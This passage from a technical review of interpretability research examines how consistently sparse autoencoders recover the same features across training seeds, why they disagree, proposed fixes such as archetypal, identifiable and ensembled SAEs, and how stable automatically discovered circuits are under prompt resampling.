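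The 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, used dictionaries half as large, and studied a different part of a different model.

How often a latent is active is one of the best clues to whether it will reappear. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, matched two of them one-to-one, and grouped the pairs by activity:

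| Activations per million tokens | Pairs | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

Individual latents vary widely around these averages. In the two rarest groups, the standard deviation is almost 0.3, so some rare latents have near-perfect partners and others have none. Common latents don't always reappear either. Paulo and Belrose found that latents with a counterpart in every run tended to be among the most active, but that a significant number of unmatched latents were more active than the fully matched ones.

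About 83% of the latent pairs (13,640 of 16,383) had cosine similarities above 0.58, the range in which Song and colleagues' automatic descriptions of the two latents usually agreed. In one poorly matched pair, one latent seemed to respond to mathematical symbols and the other to the structure of program code.

For GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the stable and unstable latents. The descriptions of unstable latents were mostly about spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", while those of stable latents were more often about phrases and meaning, such as negations like "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions and some labelled examples.

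Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much the stable and unstable latents matter. They set some latents to zero and measured how much of the variation in GPT-2's activations the SAE could still reconstruct, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when they fed that reconstruction back in. Unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones), so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. By those averages, four unstable latents together are active about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage on both measures.

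This makes seed dependence less worrying when the goal is to explain most of GPT-2's predictions. But it is less reassuring when the goal is to find a rare behaviour, because a latent that matters in one text out of a million would barely change an average over ordinary text. Song and colleagues warn that features for minority groups or low-resource languages may be among the less consistent, so researchers who keep only reproducible features could overlook them.

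### Whether ReLU or TopK SAEs are more consistent

The studies reach different conclusions about which kind of SAE is most reproducible. A standard SAE uses a ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero and keeps positive ones. Training adds an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the activations, so that few latents are active at once. A TopK SAE doesn't need this penalty because it fixes the number of active latents at k.

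Paulo and Belrose compared several types on GPT-2 and found that SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues also found standard SAEs the most stable on GPT-2:

| SAE type | Latents active per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU with L1) | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| Standard (ReLU with L1) | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
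| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

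Song and colleagues found nearly the opposite using PW-MCC, their measure of the average cosine similarity between features matched one-to-one. Of the seven SAE types they tested, TopK scored highest on both models, with 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B. Standard SAEs scored lowest on both, with 0.47 and 0.57.

The difference in metric explains at most part of this. An average can rank two SAEs differently from a count of latents above 0.7. If every latent has a partner at 0.72, all of them count as matched and the average is 0.72. If 60% match perfectly and the rest have partners at 0.5, only 60% count but the average is 0.80. However, the standard SAEs on Pythia scored too low for the metric to explain the whole difference. In the first row of the table, 81% of latents have a match at 0.7 or above in at least 95% of runs, so the average best match between two such SAEs must be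 at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.54. One-to-one matching would lower this a little, but probably not to 0.47, so the standard SAEs in the two studies must themselves have differed.

Dead latents, which are never or almost never active, are a likely cause. Song and colleagues found more of them in standard and JumpReLU SAEs than in TopK SAEs, and the distribution of similarities for their standard SAE peaked at zero. PW-MCC counts every latent, so dead ones lower the average. For dead latents alone to explain the gap on Pythia, they would have to make up roughly 40% to 50% of the standard SAE's dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss term that gives dead latents something to learn. Their standard SAEs can't have had many dead latents left, because any still close to their random starting directions would count as unstable, and only 0.3% of latents did. A filter for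 collapsed latents, like the one in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, would help to settle whether dead latents are the cause. The filter's exact cut-off made little difference in that paper because the latents split cleanly into two groups.

Another difference is that Song and colleagues chose the settings for each SAE type that gave the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia, the best TopK SAE used k = 20, the smallest value they tried, and the best standard SAE used the strongest L1 penalty they tried. The best settings for either type may therefore lie outside the range they searched. Because they chose settings this way, they also compared the types at different levels of sparsity.

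Song and colleagues' standard SAEs may have been much less sparse than their TopK SAE, which had 80 latents active on an average token. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained standard SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B with the same range of penalties. At a penalty of 0.015, an SAE with about 16,000 latents had 914 active on an average token. Song and colleagues' best penalty for Gemma was 0.03, which would reduce the number active, but probably still leave hundreds. The standard SAEs in the table above had only 62 or 91. Within each SAE type in that table, more active latents went with lower stability, so comparing a TopK SAE that has 80 active latents with a standard SAE that has several hundred would favour TopK.

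Reconstruction quality also affects stability, since SAEs that leave out fine detail can't differ in how they represent it. With about 60 latents active, standard SAEs explained 83.3% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, and TopK SAEs explained 89.2%. But this gap doesn't account for most of the difference in stability, which remained when SAEs explained similar amounts of variance. The standard SAE with 91 active latents explained 85.6% and had an unstable share of 0.6%, while the TopK SAE with 32 explained 86.2% and had an unstable share of 5.3%. JumpReLU and TopK both reached 90.2%, with unstable shares of 3.8% and 11.8%.

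The choice of language model could also partly explain the disagreement, since the two studies that favour standard SAEs compared the types on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues used Pythia and Gemma. In their results, JumpReLU ranked second-last on Pythia, with a PW-MCC of 0.49, but second on Gemma, with 0.74. However, Ghosh and colleagues found more matches for standard SAEs than for BatchTopK on Gemma. They compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data, not different seeds.

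Most plausibly, standard SAEs reproduce well when they are sparse and have few dead latents, and many of Song and colleagues' standard SAEs met neither condition. Nobody in these studies tested this by scoring one set of SAEs with both measures at matched sparsity and reconstruction, with and without the dead latents. It is also unclear why L1 SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs at the same reconstruction quality.

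### More training data

Longer training makes SAEs from different seeds more alike. Song and colleagues saw PW-MCC rise steadily during training for all seven SAE types, and BatchTopK was still improving when training ended at 500 million tokens. But researchers can't tell from the reconstruction error when the features have settled, because it converges first. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that further training then makes the decoders more similar, but that agreement lags behind on when latents are active and what they do.

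Ghosh and colleagues measured this gap with much more data. They trained four types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million. By 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to that of the 500-million-token SAE. The features were not. For Gemma, they report two measures, the share of latents with the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, and the share that also had both cosines above 0.7:

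| SAE type | Training tokens | Same partner | Same partner and both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| Standard (ReLU) | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| Standard (ReLU) | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

After 5 million tokens, two thirds of BatchTopK latents already had a consistent partner, but the average decoder cosine similarity was only 0.454. Consistent partners can still differ in meaning. For example, one latent responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its partner responded to mathematical formatting and code.

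The gain per extra token also shrank as the token count grew. For BatchTopK, the share of close matches rose by about 0.74 percentage points per million tokens between 5 and 25 million, and by 0.48 between 25 and 50 million. For standard SAEs, the gain fell from 0.64 to 0.25.

These figures don't directly measure agreement between seeds. Ghosh and colleagues compared a briefly trained SAE with a fully trained one, so a low score may only mean that the first hadn't finished training. The two SAEs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matched latents have the same number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). Since the order of latents is arbitrary, this would be very unlikely if the runs were independent. If the SAEs did share their initial weights, agreement between separate seeds is probably lower than the figures in the table.

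Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with between 10 million and 10 billion tokens and compared seeds at each amount. The unstable share of latents fell quickly at first, to about 10% at a billion tokens, then levelled off at around 8% by 10 billion. The stable share kept growing, but more and more slowly. Paulo and Belrose's SAEs shared only 42% of their latents after training on 8 billion tokens, so too little data probably doesn't explain that result.

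Good descriptions don't show that the features have stabilized, either. Ghosh and colleagues scored how well automatic descriptions predicted when latents were active. Training on more data didn't consistently raise these scores, and in several settings the SAEs trained on less data scored higher. Training on the most varied activations instead of a random sample raised the scores in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse.

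### SAEs trained on random transformers

Automatic descriptions can also score well when the language model is untrained. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that SAEs trained on randomly initialised transformers can produce latents with plausible descriptions. This may be because even an untrained transformer gives different tokens different activations. A latent can then respond to a single word, and a description that names the word will predict the latent's activity well.

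Gerasimov and colleagues tested their stability measure in the same way, by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. They kept the architecture and SAE settings from their main experiment. Many latents again had descriptions that predicted their activity well, but few of them reappeared with other seeds. In contrast, SAEs for the trained GPT-2 kept a large set of stable latents across a wide range of cosine thresholds.

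Agreement between seeds therefore showed a difference that description scores would not have reliably shown. The stable latents in the trained GPT-2 must depend on something it learned, since neither its architecture nor the SAE training procedure produced them when the weights were random. But this control used TopK SAEs, which are among the less stable types. Standard SAEs with an L1 penalty might find the same latents across seeds even in a random network, and then some of their high stability would come from the penalty instead of the model.

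## Why do sparse autoencoders disagree, and can the disagreement be removed?

SAEs with different analysis seeds can disagree for two reasons. There may be one best dictionary that training fails to find, in which case better training methods would reduce the disagreement. Or several dictionaries may fit the activations equally well, so the data give no reason to choose one over another.

### Many local optima

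The SAE training loss is non-convex and has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Gradient descent settles into one that depends on the starting weights. Many of these optima differ only in the order of their latents, and matching latents between SAEs removes that difference. SAEs still disagree after matching when their optima differ in more than order.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) points out that even with a fixed dictionary, finding the best combination of at most k latents for one activation is a non-convex problem with no known efficient solution in general. Instead of searching, an SAE's encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and keeps the largest results, which is fast but may pick the wrong latents.

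Nelson and colleagues measured the effect of this shortcut on artificial data. Each data point combined 40 of 4,096 true directions in 768 dimensions, without noise, so a perfect dictionary existed. They trained SAEs that allow negative activations, because the data contained negative coefficients. Two runs learned similar dictionaries, with an average cosine of 0.935, but the sets of latents they activated had a Jaccard index of only 0.487. When the researchers kept the same dictionaries but chose the latents with a slower search algorithm, the index rose to 0.914. An encoder that refined its answer over five steps, together with a penalty on overlapping latents, raised the index to 0.997 and the dictionary similarity to 0.999.

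So the runs disagreed on this data mostly because the encoder was too simple to find the correct decomposition. The same explanation can apply to a real language model only if its activations also have a single correct decomposition.

### When the data determine the dictionary

A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions rule out every other dictionary, apart from reordered or rescaled versions of it. An SAE has more latents than the activations have dimensions, so the same activation has infinitely many descriptions, but sparsity can rule out all but one.

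Song and colleagues base their argument on the spark condition. A dictionary A satisfies it at sparsity k if, for any two codes f and f′ with at most k active latents each, Af = Af′ implies f = f′. Equivalently, every set of 2k or fewer decoder vectors is linearly independent. For example, the decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) satisfy the condition at k = 1, because each point they can produce has only one code, but not at k = 2, because the point (1, 1) could come from the third latent alone or from the first two together.

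They then adapt Hillar and Sommer's 2015 uniqueness theorem. For a given k and number of latents F, there is a set of k·C(F, k)² sparse codes with the following property, where C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from F. Suppose dictionary A turns these codes into data points, and dictionary A′ can produce the same points from its own codes with at most k active latents. If both dictionaries satisfy the spark condition, then A′ = APD, where P reorders the latents and D rescales them. The codes also agree after the corresponding reordering and rescaling.

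For two TopK SAEs, this requires four things:

| Assumption | On real activations |
|---|---|
| At most k latents are active | True by construction for TopK SAEs, but not for standard SAEs |
| Reconstruction error is zero or nearly zero | Usually false: with 64 active latents, TopK SAEs left about 11% of the variance in GPT-2's activations unexplained |
| Decoding a sparse code and encoding the result returns the original code | Researchers can test a sample of codes, but not all of them |
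| The data include the theorem's special set of codes | Impossible to check, because nobody observes the true codes behind a model's activations |

The third assumption implies the spark condition. If Af = Af′, the encoder receives the same input in both cases and must return the same code, so f = f′.

The fourth condition requires an enormous amount of data. For the SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and k = 20, the formula gives about 10¹³³ codes, but training used only 500 million tokens. The theorem shows only that this many codes are enough, and far fewer may do. In a small artificial test with 16 features, three active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 codes, yet a TopK SAE nearly recovered the features from 50,000 data points. The theorem therefore explains how a unique dictionary is possible, but it can't establish that one exists for a given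 language model. Song and colleagues accept this, and treat high agreement on real activations as empirical evidence of consistency without a formal guarantee.

Nelson and colleagues prove a result that tolerates some reconstruction error. It uses a restricted isometry property, which requires a code z and its reconstruction Dz to have nearly the same length:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

A small δ means that latents active together are nearly perpendicular. The classical version requires this for every combination of latents, which is impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations formed by pooling the active latents of two observed activations. If reconstruction error is also low and latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations, two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes.

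They also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. In practice, two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with 40 active latents, had an average dictionary similarity of 0.813 but a Jaccard index of only 0.398 for their active latents, so they shared about 23 of the 40 on a typical token. Since researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the texts that activate it, two runs with similar decoder vectors can still lead to different interpretations.

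### Too many latents or too few

The uniqueness theorem assumes that both dictionaries have the right number of latents, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. Song and colleagues used artificial data to find out what happens when the number is wrong. In the table, recovery is the average cosine between true features and their one-to-one partners in the SAE, and agreement is the PW-MCC between two SAEs:

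| True features | Latents | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 160 latents for 80 features, several latents can learn the same feature. If one run has three latents for a feature and another has one, one-to-one matching leaves two latents without a good partner. Song and colleagues found that similarity to the true features stayed high well past the 80th-best latent, a sign of such duplicates. Recovery averages over only the 80 latents that match true features, while agreement averages over all 160, so surplus latents lower agreement but not recovery. This probably explains some of the gap between recovery (0.95) and agreement (0.77).

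With 80 latents for 800 features, an SAE has to merge features or leave some out, and different runs can do this differently. The scores in this case are partly due to chance. A nearly identical experiment with 20-dimensional activations gave 0.74 for recovery and 0.62 for agreement. Random directions in 20 dimensions would score about 0.67 for recovery, because each latent can be matched to any of the 800 features, and a little over 0.5 for agreement. These SAEs had therefore learned only a little about individual features.

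In language, a few concepts are common and most are rare, roughly following Zipf's law, in which the concept at rank i has frequency proportional to 1/i^α. Song and colleagues imitated this with ten groups of 80 features and an SAE with 80 latents. With α = 1, the number of latents each group received was proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.34. By this formula, the most common group, which produced 34% of the data, would get about 36 latents, and the rarest, which produced 3.4%, would get about two.

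They suggest that a real SAE may have surplus latents for common concepts and too few for rare ones, so both kinds of failure happen in one dictionary. Their ten-group experiment shows only the shortage, since even the most common group had fewer latents than features. In their larger simulation, with 400,000 features and 1,000 latents, latents for common features agreed more between runs than latents for rare ones, as they do on Pythia. Capacity may not be the only cause, because rare features also appear in fewer training examples.

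Recovery also depends on k, the number of active latents. In data with eight active features, recovery was highest at k = 8 and fell faster for smaller k than for larger k. Song and colleagues therefore recommend setting k to 1.2 to 1.5 times the suspected true value. But the activations in this test had only eight dimensions, where any nine directions are linearly dependent. The spark condition can't hold there with eight active features, so the test provides little evidence about cases where the theory applies.

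### Features that share a subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. They measured the effective rank of sets of decoder vectors, roughly the number of dimensions the vectors fill. For unstable latents in GPT-2, it was 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 81% for equally large sets of stable latents. They also found that the main directions of one SAE's unstable latents captured another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as the original set.

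"Subspace" may suggest something narrower than this, since an effective rank of 65% is about 500 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 65% of the variance on average. The main directions are more convincing evidence, because they worked almost equally well within and between runs. A classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their decoder vectors in one SAE also worked nearly as well on another, with an F1 score of about 0.7 in both cases (1 is perfect).

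To test whether a shared subspace could by itself make latents unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dictionary of 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in the same two-dimensional subspace. Each data point was the sum of eight features with equal weights. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on this data from several seeds. The 80 unrestricted features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true directions almost perfectly, while the 20 features in the shared subspace reappeared with a probability of about 0.25.

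The spark condition can fail here, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. An SAE can therefore replace the true directions with others and still reproduce their combined contribution.

But different choices of directions within the plane can't fully explain such a low figure. At the usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, or about 46 degrees, four evenly spaced latents would match every direction in the plane. Either the SAEs used very few latents for the plane, or many of their latents pointed partly out of it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspaces the SAEs learned for these features were more similar across seeds than expected by chance, which is compatible with imperfect recovery of the plane.

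The true directions were still present in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues took data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the well-identified features, and clustered what remained. The cluster centres were much closer to the 20 true directions than the SAE's latents were. The method required knowing how many directions to look for, and inserting the recovered directions into the SAE didn't improve its reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent in a language model has this cause.

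In the artificial model, each feature is still a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that many concepts instead form manifolds, which are curved or multidimensional sets of points. Suppose a model arranges the twelve months in a circle. An SAE could capture the circle globally, with a few latents that together span its plane, or locally, with many latents that each cover one stretch, such as December to February. Neither solution determines the direction of the axes or the boundaries between stretches. Gerasimov and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect different seeds to produce different latents.

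Dictionary size raises a similar problem. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that latents change with the size of the dictionary, and that researchers can merge latents from different dictionaries. In the months example, a small SAE's latent for winter might split into separate latents for December, January and February in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues concluded that latents are not "canonical units of analysis". If they are right, two SAEs of the same size could also split different concepts, even if both describe the activations well.

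### Archetypal SAEs and shared starting points

Fel and colleagues proposed restricting the decoder vectors, which can point in any direction in an ordinary SAE, in *Archetypal SAE* (2025). Each vector must be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The practical version averages k-means cluster centres and allows small deviations. Fel and colleagues compared it with five other methods on four vision models and reported that it made SAEs more stable.

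Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute this result to how the dictionaries were initialized. The archetypal runs all began with the same cluster centres as their decoder vectors, so their dictionaries were identical before training. Only the encoder weights and the order of the data differed. Ordinary SAEs began with different random dictionaries, so they had to converge during training to agree.

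Brzozowski and Chung separated the constraint from the shared start. They trained SAEs on DINOv2 and Pythia-160M. In the table, distance is one minus the average cosine after one-to-one matching, so lower means more alike, and R² measures reconstruction quality:

| SAE | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 R² | Pythia distance | Pythia R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
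| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

An ordinary SAE with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal SAE and reconstructed the activations better. When archetypal SAEs were trained on Pythia from different random starts, the distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the archetypal constraint had slowed convergence.

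Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with the cosine scores. The mean activation is often far from the origin, so cluster centres near it all point in roughly the same direction. On Pythia, the average cosine between different cluster centres was 0.36, and it fell to almost zero when they subtracted the mean activation first. Without this step, latents that stay near the data will look similar whatever they represent. Fel and colleagues describe a standardisation step that would remove the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung couldn't find it in the public code.

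These experiments used default settings, one layer of one language model, and the rabbit pictures from the original demonstration, so the constraint might help elsewhere. But Gerasimov and colleagues also tried archetypal SAEs on text and couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung require the encoder and decoder vectors of each latent to have an inner product of 1. This removes the freedom to enlarge one vector while shrinking the other, and limits how far their directions can diverge. They report that it increases agreement between seeds for ReLU and TopK SAEs, improves reconstruction and reduces the number of dead latents.

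### Changing the encoder or the loss

Nelson and colleagues' identifiable SAE, or iSAE, comes from their theory. They first replace TopK with AbsTopK, which keeps the k largest activations in absolute value, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. The iSAE adds a penalty that pushes latents likely to be active together towards being perpendicular. A variant called iSAE-ME also has the five-step encoder. On Pythia-160M, the changes had mixed effects:

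| SAE | Reconstruction error | Jaccard index of active latents | Dictionary similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

Allowing negative activations accounts for all of the improvement in agreement, and the penalty reversed some of it. On DINOv2, however, the penalty helped, and the iSAE had the highest Jaccard index, at 0.585 compared with 0.519 for TopK. According to the abstract, the changes lower reconstruction error and improve stability, but on real activations neither version beat TopK on both. Both versions also did worse than TopK in a test of how well researchers can remove a misleading correlation from a classifier by switching off latents. TopK scored 0.381, the iSAE 0.348 and iSAE-ME 0.293.

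The five-step encoder produced almost perfect agreement on artificial data and the worst agreement on Pythia. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is that training doesn't reach the best solution. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations have no exact sparse description, so a more powerful encoder can fit them in more ways. The low reconstruction error is consistent with both explanations.

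Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, go further and remove the linear encoder. Their method, ConSDL, finds the code for each activation by solving a separate optimisation problem, which takes more computation than a single pass through an encoder. In four vision and language settings, it improved agreement between dictionaries by 17.6% and agreement between codes by 35.9%, compared with the average of six types of SAE. The gains over the best of the six must be smaller. These results suggest that better encoding can help on real activations, so the poor result for iSAE-ME may be specific to how it was built or trained.

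Another approach is to change how the SAE's loss weights reconstruction errors. Directions in which activations vary a lot contribute most to the ordinary loss, and Gerasimov and colleagues suspected that unstable latents lie in low-variance directions. They gave those directions more weight by replacing the squared error rᵀr with rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α)r, where r is the reconstruction error, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small constant that limits the weight on directions with almost no variance. Raising α from 0 towards 1 reduced the share of unstable latents but made reconstruction substantially worse.

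Another option is to order the latents, training the SAE so that the first few give a rough reconstruction and each larger group improves it. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Wang and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that it made features more consistent. Any benefit has to come from requiring the smaller groups to reconstruct the input on their own, since matching already ignores order. Nesting doesn't reliably increase agreement, however. Song and colleagues tested a related design, the Matryoshka SAE, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, and its PW-MCC on Pythia was 0.63, compared with 0.77 for a BatchTopK SAE without nesting.

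### Combining several runs

Researchers can train several SAEs and combine them instead of making each run reproducible. Gadgil and colleagues did this in 2025 by ensembling, which in its simplest form joins the dictionaries of independently trained SAEs into one. The combined dictionary keeps features that only one run found, but it also keeps duplicates and grows with every run.

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with mutual feature regularisation, which pushes them to align with one another. Song and colleagues list it among the proposed solutions. However, when SAEs are trained to agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence about the model.

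Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several independent SAEs and removed any whose cosine similarity with an earlier one was 0.7 or more. They initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens. With only a modest number of source SAEs, the new SAE had few unstable latents and explained nearly as much variance as the original. Classifiers that used a single latent became slightly more accurate (0.673 instead of 0.656), and automatic descriptions scored higher (0.850 instead of 0.818). Results were slightly worse on two tests that remove information by switching off latents, with one score falling from 0.107 to 0.090.

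The main drawback is having to train all the source SAEs, although researchers only need to do this once for each layer. Some of the gain in stability comes from the selection itself, because the method picks latents that reappear across runs. A stricter test would build two pools from separate sets of runs and compare the results. Some latents became less reproducible during the final training, so directions that differ between seeds may still be useful for reconstruction.

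### Does stability show that features are real?

Researchers often treat a latent that reappears across seeds as more likely to be something the model uses. This is reasonable if independent runs could easily have produced different latents, but a method can also give consistent results for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gives essentially the same result every time on the same data, yet few researchers would conclude that each component is a concept.

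Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where runs start far apart and move closer together. Fixing the seed can be enough to produce stability. Stabilisation is better evidence because a shared starting point can't explain it, but a bias built into the training method still could. For example, an SAE forced to use too few active latents might consistently merge the same two features. Song and colleagues accept that consistent dictionaries can still give unfaithful explanations, and want researchers to test faithfulness separately.

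Instability doesn't prove that latents are wrong, either. In Song and colleagues' experiment with surplus latents, two SAEs could each recover the true features well and still disagree with each other. A conclusion about a model can also be more reproducible than the latents behind it. In *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, SAEs with different analysis seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but a measure of where causal effects were located was stable across physics networks with different training seeds.

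Researchers disagree about how to respond to this. According to Song and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose view SAE features as a "pragmatic decomposition", a useful way to divide up activations but not necessarily the only correct one. On this view, researchers should expect disagreement between seeds and judge an SAE by what it helps them do. The low-rank subspaces, manifolds and splitting latents all support this view, because each is a reason several dictionaries could be equally good.

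Song and colleagues reply that much of the disagreement is avoidable, as their scores for TopK SAEs suggest. They add that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable, and they want researchers to report consistency alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Their results show that how much SAEs disagree depends heavily on the method, but they don't show that the disagreement can be eliminated.

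Nelson and colleagues take a stricter position, writing that if two SAEs find different candidate mechanisms, the two "surely cannot both be correct". This holds if the model has one true set of features. But if the latents are different axes for the same subspace, both SAEs may be right about the subspace, and the mistake would be to treat either set of axes as the model's own. Researchers who claim that a particular latent represents January need to find that latent again with other seeds, while those who claim only that the model represents the months in a certain plane just need to find the plane again.

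## How much does a discovered circuit change when the model stays the same?

If two searches of one model find IOI circuits that share only half of their connections, then the same overlap between circuits from two different models is not evidence that the models differ. Researchers therefore have to measure how much the circuit varies within one model before they compare models.

### How automatic circuit discovery works

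Most of the studies below use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feedforward blocks, plus the model's input and output. An edge runs from one node to any later node that reads its output. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The search has four steps:

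1. Researchers write pairs of prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt changes the information that determines the answer, for example by using other names. They also choose a metric, usually how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John".
2. For each pair, EAP-IG estimates how much the metric would change if one edge carried its value from the corrupted prompt while the rest of the model ran on the clean one. It does this for every edge.
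3. It averages each edge's scores over all the pairs.
4. It ranks the edges and applies a cut-off. This can be a fixed share of edges, or the smallest set that recovers a target level of performance (often 80%) with the rest of the model ablated.

Measuring the effects in step 2 exactly takes two runs of the model per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts on GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching (EAP), the older method that EAP-IG refines, estimates them from gradients instead. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, write its score for the edge from component u to component v as

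score(u → v) = (xᵤ − x′ᵤ)ᵀ · ∂L/∂xᵥ.

Here xᵤ and x′ᵤ are the activations at u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∂L/∂xᵥ is the rate at which the metric L changes with the input to v. EAP measures this rate only at the clean prompt, where the metric may have levelled off. Suppose L = min(x, 1), with x = 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers L from 1 to 0, but the rate at x = 2 is zero, so EAP scores the edge zero. EAP-IG averages the rate over several points between the two prompts. In this example, the rate is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the difference of 2 gives 1, which matches the drop in L.

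None of these steps uses random numbers, unless researchers corrupt the prompts by adding random noise. With the same model, prompts and settings, EAP-IG returns the same circuit apart from tiny numerical errors, whereas SAEs also depend on the training seed. When a study of EAP-IG reports results for several "seeds", the seed usually selects the prompts, so changing it changes the analysis data.

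### Resampling the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that researchers want the average effect of each edge over all prompts of a given kind but can only estimate it from a finite sample. Small errors in the estimate can then determine whether an edge is included in the circuit, because an edge just above the cut-off in one sample may fall just below it in the next.

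In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often close to half its mean, both on IOI and on a greater-than task, in which the model completes a range of years with an end year later than the start year. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean. Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of a tenth of the mean. That is precise enough to pick out the strongest edges, but not to rank edges whose averages differ by a few percent, and edges near the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit may well be that close.

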